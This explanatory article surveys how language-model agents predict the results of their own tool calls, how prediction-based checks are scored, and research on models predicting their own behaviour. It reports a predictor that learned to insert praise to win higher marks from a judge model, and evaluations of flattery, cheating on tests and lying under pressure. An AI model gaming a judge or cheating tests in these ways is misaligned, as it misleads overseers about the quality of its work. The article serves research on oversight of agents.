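# Self-prediction and error detection in language-model agents that use tools

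## What does it mean for an agent to predict its own tool calls?

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by letting a large language model call tools, which are functions outside the model that search the web, run shell commands, edit customer records or move money. The model writes a request, ordinary software executes it, and the result returns to the model as text. Most mistakes do little harm because the agent can try again, for example by rewording a bad search, but a payment to the wrong account can be hard to reverse.

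Self-prediction here means a model predicting what its own tool call will do, which action it will take next, or whether it will succeed at its task. These predictions can help an agent plan. They could also serve as a safeguard, since software can stop a call before it runs if the model predicts a bad result. Whether that works depends on how good the predictions are and on what the agent does with them.

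### The agent loop and its two distributions

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps. The developer's application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments in a structured format. The application executes the code, then sends the output back in a second request, and the model writes a final answer or further calls. The guide gives issuing refunds for a lost order as an example of what a tool might do. The model never runs anything itself, so there is a gap between when it finishes writing a call and when the application executes it. Any check based on prediction has to happen in that gap.

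Some notation makes the roles precise. Write $a_t$ for the action at step $t$ (here, a tool call) and $o_{t+1}$ for the observation that the tool returns. The history is everything so far, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, with the user's request inside $o_0$. The actor is the model in the role of choosing the next action:

$$a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t).$$

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) also defines an agent's policy as a mapping from histories to probability distributions over actions. The definition uses probabilities because actions are sampled at random, so the same conversation can end in a correct call on one run and a wrong one on the next.

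The environment also has a state $s_t$, which the agent never sees whole. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, describe an agent at work in a company's digital workspace. The state there comprises millions of files, configurations and logs, while the observation after an update to a customer's record is just the new record, a success message or an error. A predictor estimates that observation before anything runs:

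$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The usual name for such a predictor is a world model. Because it has the history to go on and not the state, even an ideal one must average over the states that the history leaves open:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid s, a_t).$$

So a prediction can fail because the model lacks facts about the current state (the first factor) or because it misunderstands how the tool behaves (the second). If a colleague refunded an order an hour ago and nothing in the history records it, a predictor that understands the refund tool perfectly will still get the result wrong. To address this, Li, Inan and colleagues propose letting the predictor make read-only queries to the real environment before it makes its prediction.

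One language model can both generate a tool call and predict the tool's response because the call is text and the response usually is too. A language model assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, so that $p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ for a continuation $y$ of a text $x$. The continuation is a call when $x$ is the history, and a response when $x$ also includes the call. *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* (Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2025) uses the same symbol and parameters $\theta$ for both, writing $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for a tool call $y$ given a prompt $x$, and $\pi_\theta(z \mid x, y)$ for the resulting state $z$.

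In practice, the prompt determines whether the model chooses actions or predicts their results. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) has one prompt that asks for the best next actions and another that tells the model it is a world model and asks what the agent will observe after a candidate action. The predictor prompt in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) gives the model the task, the history, the current observation and the action, and asks it to reason step by step before predicting the next observation. *EvoBelief* (2026) separates the two roles more strictly, with a predictor prompt that forbids the model to propose, edit or select an action.

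A model that is good at writing tool calls may not be equally good at predicting their results. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report on models that the Qwen team trained to simulate agent environments, research on language-model agents has concentrated almost entirely on the policy, which chooses the agent's actions. A model can therefore have had a lot of practice writing calls but very little predicting what they return.

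Predictions also differ in how much they contain. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, distinguishes predictors that write out the complete next state from those that write only the change. Writing only the change suits web pages, which run to thousands of tokens although a typical click alters a handful of elements. Guo and colleagues reduce prediction further, to a two-way classification in which the start of each predicted state marks it as a pass or an error. In *EvoBelief*, each prediction has several fields, including the expected outcome, whether the action is feasible, whether it advances the goal, and any critical unknown.

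### A refund of the wrong amount

Suppose a customer bought three items for €120 and one of them, a €45 lamp, arrived broken, so the shop owes €45. The agent has the order in its history and drafts a refund call, with the amount in cents, as payment systems commonly require. It writes 12000, the price of the whole order, instead of 4500.

One thing the model could predict is the outcome of the call. A good predictor will forecast a success message, a refund of 12000 (€120) and a charge with nothing left on it. That forecast is correct, so the mistake shows only when the forecast is compared with what the customer was owed. A predictor that outputs only "success" or "error" will correctly output "success" and miss the mistake. If the forecast instead states that the customer gets back €120 and keeps two working items, the comparison can reveal the mistake. It therefore helps that *EvoBelief*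 has separate fields for the goal and the outcome.

A model can also predict its own next action. Before any draft exists, the shop could ask the model whether it will refund the lamp or the whole order, or what it will do if the payment system returns an error. Whether the answer is correct depends on the model itself, so the shop can check it by running the model and seeing what it does. But asking the question changes the prompt. The model states its intention after a history that includes the question and acts after a history that doesn't, so the stated intention and the real action may differ. Formally, the model's statement is an estimate of $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, produced by the same network that defines $\pi$.

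An agent can also predict whether it will succeed at the task. The probability of success is $p(R = 1 \mid h_t)$, where $R = 1$ if the customer ends up with €45 and $R = 0$ otherwise. The model might output its estimate as a percentage, before it starts or after it has drafted the call. The task can fail even when the call succeeds. Our agent could correctly predict that it will refund the whole order and that the payment will go through, and still mistakenly put its chance of success at 95%.

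If the agent had written 45000, Stripe, a payments company, would have returned an error, because a refund can't exceed what remains on the charge. An agent can read an error and try again. Under the Go type definitions for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, tool authors should report errors inside the result so that the model can see them and correct itself. But 12000 is a valid amount. The sample response in Stripe's *Create a refund* contains the amount and the status "succeeded", and nothing in such a response shows whether the shop owed the money. This is a silent failure, a wrong action that produces no error message. Some actions return even less information. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change the state of a system without producing informative output.

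The shop also cannot easily take the money back. According to Stripe's *Cancel a refund*, the programming interface can cancel only refunds that still await some action by the customer. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* mentions a "very short window" in which a merchant can cancel by hand from the dashboard. Adyen, another payments company, states in *Can I reverse a refund?* that "Refunds are final", though it suggests that the merchant can try to charge the card again. If the agent had instead refunded too little by writing 450, the shop could have sent the rest in a second refund, since Stripe accepts several partial refunds on one charge.

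When an agent makes a visible, reversible mistake, it can read the result and repair the damage, so prediction adds speed but perhaps little else. If the call is irreversible, the result arrives too late to help, and if the failure is silent, the result doesn't show that anything went wrong. Catching these mistakes therefore requires information available before execution. Guo and colleagues make the related point that checking a mathematical solution many times has no consequences, but making several payments is unacceptable even if one of them is right.

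A simpler safeguard is to label the tools. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only, destructive, or safe to repeat with the same arguments, and the client program can use these hints to decide when to ask a person for confirmation. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that an unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive by default, and that clients should distrust labels from servers they do not trust. But the refunds of 4500 and 12000 go through the same tool and so carry the same labels. Telling the good refund from the bad one requires checking the particular call. Asking for confirmation on every refund would catch the error, but a person would have to review each one.

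### How to score a check

In a hypothetical case, an agent drafts 1,000 tool calls, 100 of which are wrong, and a check based on predictions flags some of them before they run.

| Invented example | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calls | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct calls | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of wrong calls that the check flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct calls that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are wrong, 80 of 125, or 64%. Although the false-alarm rate seems low, more than a third of the interruptions are needless.

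Precision depends heavily on how often the agent errs and, other things equal, is lower for better agents. If only 10 calls in 1,000 are wrong, the same check catches 8 of them but also stops about 50 good calls, so precision falls to roughly 14%. Plain accuracy is even less informative. The check classifies 935 of the 1,000 original calls correctly, or 93.5%, but a check that never flags anything would reach 90%.

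Guo and colleagues also use "precision" for the share of a system's final outputs that are correct. By that definition, the check in the table would have a precision of nearly 98% (855 of the 875 calls let through), compared with 64% by the definition used here.

Many checks produce a risk score instead of a yes or no, and the operator picks the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises how well the score performs across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random wrong call gets a higher risk score than a random correct one, with ties counted as half. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one wrong and one correct call. If the wrong call has the higher score in 81,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

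AUROC measures only how well a model's scores rank correct calls above incorrect ones. Halving every score changes the stated probabilities but not the AUROC. Calibration measures whether those probabilities match how often the calls are correct. For example, about 90% of the calls that a model rates 90% likely to be correct should be correct. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If 900 of 1,000 calls were correct and the model rated every call 90% likely to be correct, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because identical scores cannot separate correct calls from incorrect ones.

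Calibration matters for deciding which calls to stop. Suppose a human review costs the shop €3 and always finds the error, while an unreviewed wrong refund loses the €75 overpaid to the lamp customer. Review then saves money on average when $75p > 3$, or when the probability $p$ of an error is above 4%. Under the same rule, the shop would almost never review a harmless search. A score that only ranks calls by risk does not show which calls are above 4%.

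### One network or two

The actor and the predictor can share all, some or none of their parameters. Li, Wang and colleagues identify these three arrangements and remark that papers rarely present the arrangement they use as a choice.

With full sharing, one model uses the same weights for both tasks, and only the prompt changes. In the refund case, the model drafts the call and then predicts what the payment system will return. This does not require further training, but Guo and colleagues fine-tune one network on pairs of prompt and tool call and on triplets of prompt, tool call and result, so that training on both tasks updates the same $\theta$.

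In partial sharing, all roles use a common network, but each has its own adapter or, in simpler cases, just its own prompt. Adapters are often used. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies the large network. In the common low-rank form, a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. *Evidence-Based Actor-Verifier Reasoning for Echocardiographic Agents* (2026) studies agents that interpret heart ultrasound and attaches separate adapters for a first actor, a verifier and a second-attempt actor to one frozen network. A verifier judges an answer and need not forecast an observation, but the engineering is the same. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) sets up two options on a frozen base, either a single policy for all roles or one adapter for each type of role.

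When the agent and the world model are separate models, they share no weights. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) writes the agent as $\pi_\theta$ and the world model as $\mathcal{W}_\phi$ to show this. The parameters $\theta$ and $\phi$ can then change independently, and one world model can serve many agents. However, this setup requires running a second model, and the two models may describe the same state in different terms.

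Even when a separate network predicts the results of an agent's tool calls, the agent may still be the one judging those results. In *How To Train Your World Model*, the actor proposes several candidate actions, a world model predicts the observation that would follow each one, and the actor then scores those predictions. For the refund, a second network might accurately predict that €120 will leave the shop's account, but the network that wrote 12000 would still decide whether €120 is the right amount.

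## How accurately do models predict what an action will do?

A check built on a prediction can only be as good as the prediction, whichever network makes it. Researchers have measured accuracy mainly by showing a model two possible results and asking which one is real, or by having it write out the result and comparing its answer with what the environment returned. Writing out the result is closer to what an agent needs but much harder to score.

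### Choosing the next page

In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether models could predict the result of an action on a web page. They took 100 instructions from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites such as a shop and a forum, and had people record the correct actions. Given the current page and the correct action, a model chose between the page that came next and another page from the same session with very similar text. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 54.75%, where guessing gives 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did barely better than guessing, and people did far better than any of the models. Chae and colleagues concluded that these models have no world model.

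That conclusion now looks too strong. In *R-WoM* (October 2025), Mei, Guo and colleagues gave the same kind of test to three models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 77%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored near chance on the earlier test, so unless the two teams used very different versions of that model, most of the gap must come from differences between the tests. Mei and colleagues added desktop tasks and left out the first and last steps of each session. According to their formula, the model also saw the reasoning that the agent had written before it acted. Such reasoning often states what a click is for, which would make the right page easier to pick.

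Both tests are also small. The percentages in *R-WoM* are consistent with a test set of about 100 items. At that size, chance can move a score by eight points or more in either direction, so the order of the three models is uncertain.

Chae and colleagues also tested whether knowing the outcomes of actions helps a model choose between them. The four models had to pick the correct action from ten candidates, and they averaged 49% when they saw only the current page. When the prompt also showed the page that each action leads to, GPT-4o improved from 53% to 73%, still choosing the wrong action about a quarter of the time. These were the real pages, so the gain roughly measures how much perfect predictions would help GPT-4o.

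High accuracy on single steps does not imply high accuracy over many steps. If a predictor gets each step right with probability $q$, and its errors are independent, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $q^n$. With $q = 0.86$, that is 47% for five steps and 22% for ten. Real errors are not independent, and some never matter, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Mei and colleagues tested longer sequences by asking models for a complete plan given only the goal and the first screen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged whether each plan agreed with a procedure taken from the software's tutorials. Only 50% to 65% of the plans did, which Mei and colleagues interpret as a failure over long horizons. But the models also now had to propose the actions themselves instead of choosing between two answers. When the prompt included the relevant tutorial, agreement rose to between 85% and 95%. Some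 of that gain is expected because the judge's reference procedure also came from the tutorials. Still, it suggests that the models mainly lacked knowledge of how the particular program works. In one example, an agent has to insert a screenshot at the cursor. It loses the cursor's position and gets stuck without the tutorial, but finds the "Insert Image" command with it.

### Writing out the result

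In a working agent, the predictor must write the result of an action rather than choose between two answers. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (science experiments), TextWorld (text adventures), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and StableToolBench (calls to many different web tools). A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the prompted model that did best in most of the tests and for a small model that the researchers trained on recorded responses.

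| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Adding three examples to the prompt made a large difference in the first three environments. It raised GPT-5's score on SciWorld from 13% to 49%. Three examples can't teach a model much science, so the low scores without them probably reflect unfamiliar wording as much as poor prediction.

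The trained model achieved its near-perfect scores with information that an agent working in a real company rarely gets. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the researchers gave the model a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent can't see, such as what is inside a closed drawer. The model therefore had to learn the rules of the environment but did not have to guess its hidden contents.

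StableToolBench is the closest of the five environments to ordinary tool calls. The trained model reproduced about half of the tool responses there exactly, and its accuracy was still rising at 160,000 training examples, whereas accuracy in the household, science and adventure environments levelled off at around 20,000.

*From Word to World* also reports a more practical test, in which an agent works through a task inside the predictor's simulation and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. They divide the success rate of the replayed plans by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that the two success rates are equal. With the trained Qwen model as the simulator, the average ratio over seven agents was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. With a trained Llama model,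 the averages were 0.98, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.76, in the same order.

These ratios show that exact match can be misleading. TextWorld has a lower exact-match score than WebShop (71% against 79%), yet plans made in its simulation transfer much better to the real environment. A TextWorld state can have several correct descriptions, so many of the "errors" are only differences in wording. The TextWorld tasks were also easy, and agents succeeded 99% of the time in the real environment. In WebShop, the predictor has to invent the products that a search would return, and a plan to buy an invented product fails in the real shop. Starting the simulation from real search results raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1.

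*Qwen-AgentWorld*, from June 2026, extends the test to real software in seven domains. The Qwen team trained its predictors in three stages. They began with next-token training on records of what environments return and on texts about subjects such as law, medicine and finance, largely ignoring responses that only repeat the request, since a model learns little from them. They then trained the predictors on about 7,000 examples in which the model reasons in writing before it predicts. The last stage was reinforcement learning, with nine-tenths of the reward from a judge model and the rest from programs that check the prediction against fixed rules.

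The team's benchmark has 2,170 steps that agents took in real environments. GPT-5.2 compares each predicted response with the real one and rates the prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The score is the average of these ratings, rescaled to 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 requires an exact match only where the answer is fully determined, such as when a command prints a file that the agent wrote earlier. It accepts any plausible value for a time stamp or a process number.

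| Domain | What the model predicts | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Windows and their contents | 70.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Model Context Protocol tools | Tool responses | 70.1 | GPT-5.4 |
| Software engineering | File contents, test output | 68.5 | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B |
| Android | The next screen | 61.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Terminal | Command output | 59.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
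| Web browsing | The next page | 54.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Web search | Search results | 37.8 | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B |

The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored highest overall at 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. A gap this small on the developers' own benchmark doesn't show that their model is the better predictor. The effect of the training is clearer because the team also tested the models it started from. Training raised the larger model's score from 54.7 to 58.7 and the smaller model's from 47.7 to 56.4. Newer proprietary models did not always score higher than older ones. On Model Context Protocol tools, Claude Opus 4.8, one of the two newest in the comparison, scored 54.9, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 69.9.

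Web search is the hardest to predict for the same reason as in WebShop. A model can't work out by reasoning what a changing index will return today. Factuality was also the weakest of the five dimensions overall, while format and consistency were the strongest, so predictions look right more often than they are correct. This is a problem for a safety check, because a predicted refund receipt can have every field in place and still give the wrong balance.

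The Qwen team also found some transfer between domains. Reinforcement learning on terminal data alone raised scores by 11.8 points in web search and 11.5 in software engineering. The team takes this as evidence that the model had learned how environments behave in general, but part of the improvement could come from learning what the judge rewards. The gains appeared within the first ten training steps, and the rewards used the same five dimensions as the benchmark.

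### What each score can hide

Suppose the payment system would return "refund succeeded amount 12000 currency eur" for our refund call, and the model predicts the same text but with 4500 instead of 12000. Whether this counts as a good prediction depends heavily on the scoring method.

The difficulty of a two-way choice depends on the wrong alternative. If the alternative to the true receipt is a list of orders, a model can choose correctly without looking at the amount. Drawing a similar page from the same session, as Chae and colleagues did, makes the choice harder but does not ensure that the two pages differ in the detail that matters. The format also tests only recognition, and a model that recognises the right amount might not have produced it. The pass-or-error labels of Guo and colleagues are also a two-way choice.

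Exact match would correctly reject the prediction of 4500. But it would also reject a prediction that got the refund exactly right if the real response contained a random reference number, as responses from payment systems usually do. This helps explain why every prompted model scored zero on StableToolBench, and it means those zeros don't show that the models couldn't predict anything about what the tools would do.

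Softer measures have the opposite problem. Word-level F1 combines the share of predicted words that appear in the real text with the share of real words that appear in the prediction. Our two receipts share five of six words, so the wrong prediction gets an F1 of 83%. On StableToolBench, the trained Qwen model had an F1 of 79% but matched only 49% of responses exactly. Embedding similarity works on meaning instead of words. A model converts each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

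$$\text{sim}(\hat{o}, o) = \frac{v(\hat{o}) \cdot v(o)}{\lVert v(\hat{o}) \rVert \, \lVert v(o) \rVert}.$$

Unlike exact match, this score allows for differences in wording. But two receipts that differ only in the amount are about the same thing, so their vectors will usually be close. The score will then be high even though the prediction gets the amount wrong, which is the only detail that matters to the shop.

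A judge model can recognise that the amount on a receipt is wrong, but averaging its marks can hide the error. A receipt with the lowest mark for factuality and full marks for format, consistency, realism and quality still averages 4.2 out of 5. Judges also differ in strictness. The Qwen team compared three and found Gemini 3 Flash the most lenient and GPT-5.2 the strictest, although they ranked the models in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99). A score of 58 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it, and it does not mean that 58% of predictions were right.

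Training against a judge also risks rewarding a model for something other than accuracy. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen model began to insert praise into its predictions, such as a remark that the operation had completed with all fields correctly filled in. This raised its marks without making the predictions more accurate. The rule-checking programs were partly a defence against this, because praise does not affect their results.

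All of these methods usually produce an average over many actions, most of them routine. A check on tool calls depends on good predictions for unusual actions, where several of the known causes of failure occur.

### Missing facts

Predictors most often get the state of the environment from a summary in their prompt. A person or program must choose what to include in the summary before it is clear what the prediction will depend on. Li, Inan and colleagues give an example in which a customer's record points to an account, the account determines which policy applies, and the policy points to an exception that decides the result. If the summary leaves out the exception, the prediction will be wrong.

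In their alternative, the predictor can make up to six read-only queries, choosing each one in light of the answers so far, and can run short programs when the result requires an exact calculation or edit. They also prove how much this can save in an idealised case. Suppose the deciding fact lies at the end of a chain of $D$ lookups, and each lookup reveals which of $K$ items to read next. A predictor that chooses as it goes needs at most $D + 1$ reads. One that must choose all its reads in advance needs at least

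$$\left(1 - \delta - \frac{1}{\beta}\right) K^D$$

reads to keep its error rate at or below $\delta$, where $\beta$ is the length of the deciding fact in bits. With three lookups, ten options at each, a 10% error rate and a ten-bit fact, that is 4 reads against 800. Few real databases are such perfect mazes, but the customer's record does have this shape.

The evidence that this works in practice is indirect, because it comes from task success. An agent works out a complete run in simulation, and the researchers then execute that run for real. On retail customer-service tasks with GPT-5.4, the success rate was 5% when the simulator relied on one fixed prompt and 49% when it could make queries. The same method, using the untrained version of the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model's network, beat that model by about 12 points on average across three benchmarks. Access to current facts seems to have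 helped more than training on how environments behave, although the ability to run programs accounts for some of the gain.

Instructions also leave out facts. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to clear a workbench that has a mug, a 50 kg cable spool and a coffee stain on it. The instruction does not mention that the spool is too heavy for one agent or that the stain needs a cloth. To act well, the agent must infer which actions are possible from the state of the environment.

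Wang and colleagues report that language-model agents succeed on 85% to 96% of tasks when the instruction fully specifies the action, but on only 29% to 53% when feasibility depends on facts the instruction omits. This contrast overstates the effect of the missing facts, because the lower range comes from a single category that combines tools, teamwork and several steps. Most of the leading models succeeded on 77% to 93% of tasks when the only difficulty was noticing that a job needs a second agent, and on 73% to 90% when it was finding the right tool. The benchmark also measures task completion and does not record predictions, so an agent may have foreseen the problem and failed for another reason.

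In one experiment that bears on what a predictor needs, Wang and colleagues gave the models a complete description of the environment instead of only the part they had explored. Qwen2.5-72B then solved 84% of the tool tasks, up from 56%, because it no longer had to search for the tools. But on tasks that required teamwork without saying so, its success rate fell from 65% to 43%. Wang and colleagues think the irrelevant details obscured the weight limit. If they are right, putting the whole state into the prompt is a poor way to deal with hidden facts, and targeted queries help by leaving out irrelevant details as well as by saving space.

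### Faulty actions

The records of past actions used to train a predictor may contain few mistakes. In *MLE-World* (October 2026), Ko, Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to predict what agents' machine-learning programs would print, including error messages and the final score, because running such a program can take hours. To address the shortage of mistakes, they kept failed runs in the training data, arguing that a predictor trained only on clean runs is least accurate on buggy programs, where the agent most needs accurate predictions. Of nearly 500,000 training programs, 52% crashed and 7% ran out of time.

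They chose their data for this reason, and *From Word to World* offers some related evidence for it. A SciWorld simulator trained only on GPT-4o's sessions worked badly for the weaker GPT-4o mini, with a transfer ratio of 0.49. Training it on the same number of sessions from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. Weaker agents take unusual actions, and a simulator trained only on competent behaviour has little data for predicting the results.

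MLE-World's predicted output agreed with the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, according to a judge model that matched human labels in 96.7% of cases. The best prompted model, a version of DeepSeek V4, scored 41.1%. But the new programs came from the same 17 tasks as the training data. On three tasks that MLE-World had never seen, its accuracy was 53.3% and DeepSeek's was 42.1%.

Even with so many failures in its training data, MLE-World did better on programs that ran cleanly.

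| Real result | Programs | Output predicted correctly | Type of result predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 525 | 86.8% | 95.6% |
| Crash | 1,094 | 76.0% | 83.7% |
| Ran out of time | 81 | 46.1% | 61.7% |

Here, the type of result means the kind of error, if any. Accuracy differs between types largely because some errors are easier to see in the code than others. The model identified every syntax error, since these are visible in the program's text. It identified only half of the index errors, which typically depend on the size of the data at run time, though there were only 26 of them. To predict a timeout, it has to estimate the running time from the number of training rounds and the sizes of the dataset and the model being trained.

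Because the predictions are often wrong, Ko and colleagues added a gate that decides when to run a program for real. The first token of each prediction names one of 82 types of result, including a clean run. The probability of the likeliest type serves as the model's confidence:

$$p_{\max}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the program with its data description and time limit, and $c$ is a type of result. If the confidence is below a threshold, the agent runs the program. Otherwise it carries on as if the prediction were true. The threshold is 0.50 for predicted successes and higher, 0.56 or 0.83, for predicted failures, because a crashing program usually stops within seconds and is cheap to run. The agent always runs a program with a new best predicted score, and never runs one that it expects to time out.

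Accuracy rose with confidence, which the gate relies on. Across five search methods, the gate cut the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40%. The submitted programs' average percentile on competition leaderboards changed by between −0.9 and +4.7 points, mostly within the margin of error. In a separate comparison, the gate needed 19% less running time than one that skipped runs at random, with a similar final result.

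The gate works because the only downside of running a doubtful program is the time it takes. The shop must not issue a doubtful refund just to see what happens, so low confidence would have to trigger a read-only query or a human review instead. The confidence score also covers only whether and how the program crashes, so a similar score would not flag the refund of 12000.

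## Can agents predict their own behaviour and success?

Nearly everything that determines a model's behaviour is in its prompt and weights, whereas what a tool returns can also depend on outside facts, such as what a colleague did to an order an hour ago. A model might therefore predict its own behaviour better than any other model can, which would be a good reason to have it make those predictions itself. That reason no longer holds if another model with the same information predicts the behaviour just as well.

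### Predicting an answer before giving it

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models hypothetical questions about themselves. A typical question gave a prompt and asked what the second character of the model's response would be. Others asked whether the model would answer with an even number or pick the option that brings in more money. The researchers found the true answer by giving the model the same prompt in a separate conversation. They asked about a property of the response because a model could answer "what would you say?" just by responding to the prompt. The model had to answer without reasoning in writing first.

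Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. That gain could come from patterns in the examples that any model could learn, so they trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour and compared how well the two predicted it.

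| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

The self-prediction advantage holds for both models, so it can't be due to one being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

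In a further test, the researchers changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on any more questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about its old behaviour, its predictions should have matched that behaviour more often than the new one.

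Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Given the prompt "Near the summits of Mount", it may internally compute its continuation, "Fuji", and then read off the second letter, "u". They didn't test this mechanism, but it would explain why the trained models could not beat the most-common-answer baseline when the response was long, for example when they had to predict the main character of a story they would write. A network can't simulate a whole story in the computation that produces one token.

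The advantage also disappeared when the models had to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", which is closer to how an agent behaves with customers. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time.

The shop can learn which single call the refund agent would write by letting it write the call without executing it. A prediction would be more useful for a long run with many calls, but the models failed on long outputs.

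### Does it take introspection?

Binder and colleagues call this ability introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition, which counts a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same or less computation. They compare a model that meets only a weaker definition to a patient who reads a thermometer that someone else used on him and correctly reports a fever. Anyone who can see the thermometer could report the same thing.

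Their experiments are about a different kind of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. If the network gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, the software picks that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

so a higher temperature $T$ makes unlikely tokens more common. Song and colleagues asked two GPT and two Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then say whether their own temperature was high or low. When the request was for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", and when it was for a factual one they answered "low", largely regardless of the real setting. Other models then guessed the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. The model that had written the sentence was no more accurate than the others, and none did better than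 chance.

This test was very hard to pass because the temperature acts after the network has computed its scores. Its only trace is in the output, which an outsider can read too. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence about choices that the weights determine, and Song and colleagues themselves cite the earlier study as evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models but calls this self-modelling. A model has an advantage because its predictions and its behaviour draw on the same learned abstractions, so it need not be aware of its own processing. Lindsey also describes an objection from an earlier paper by Song, which found that models predict other models better the more those models resemble them. Since a model resembles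 itself most, its advantage might be only the extreme case of this pattern. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly distinguishes privileged access from monitoring the process that produces a decision.

For checking tool calls, awareness matters less than whether the advantage is real and covers the behaviour being checked. The evidence since then conflicts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families do, even when those models are stronger. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no advantage in a test with the two-model design. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to judge claims about their own behaviour and about the other's, and each judged claims about the other as well as the other model did. Limited capability may partly explain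 this result, since both models are small and GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the 2024 study, had an advantage of less than one point. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also calls the results mixed.

### Asking an agent what it would do

A shop is more likely to ask a model how it would handle a complaint than to fine-tune it on 30,000 facts about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well such answers predict behaviour, using twelve model configurations and nine evaluations that cover flattery, cheating on tests, lying under pressure and breaches of policy by agents. Each evaluation measures how often a model behaves in a certain way in different situations. The model also estimates these rates, and the score is the correlation between the estimated and measured rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relation.

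| Source of the estimate | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
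| Measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

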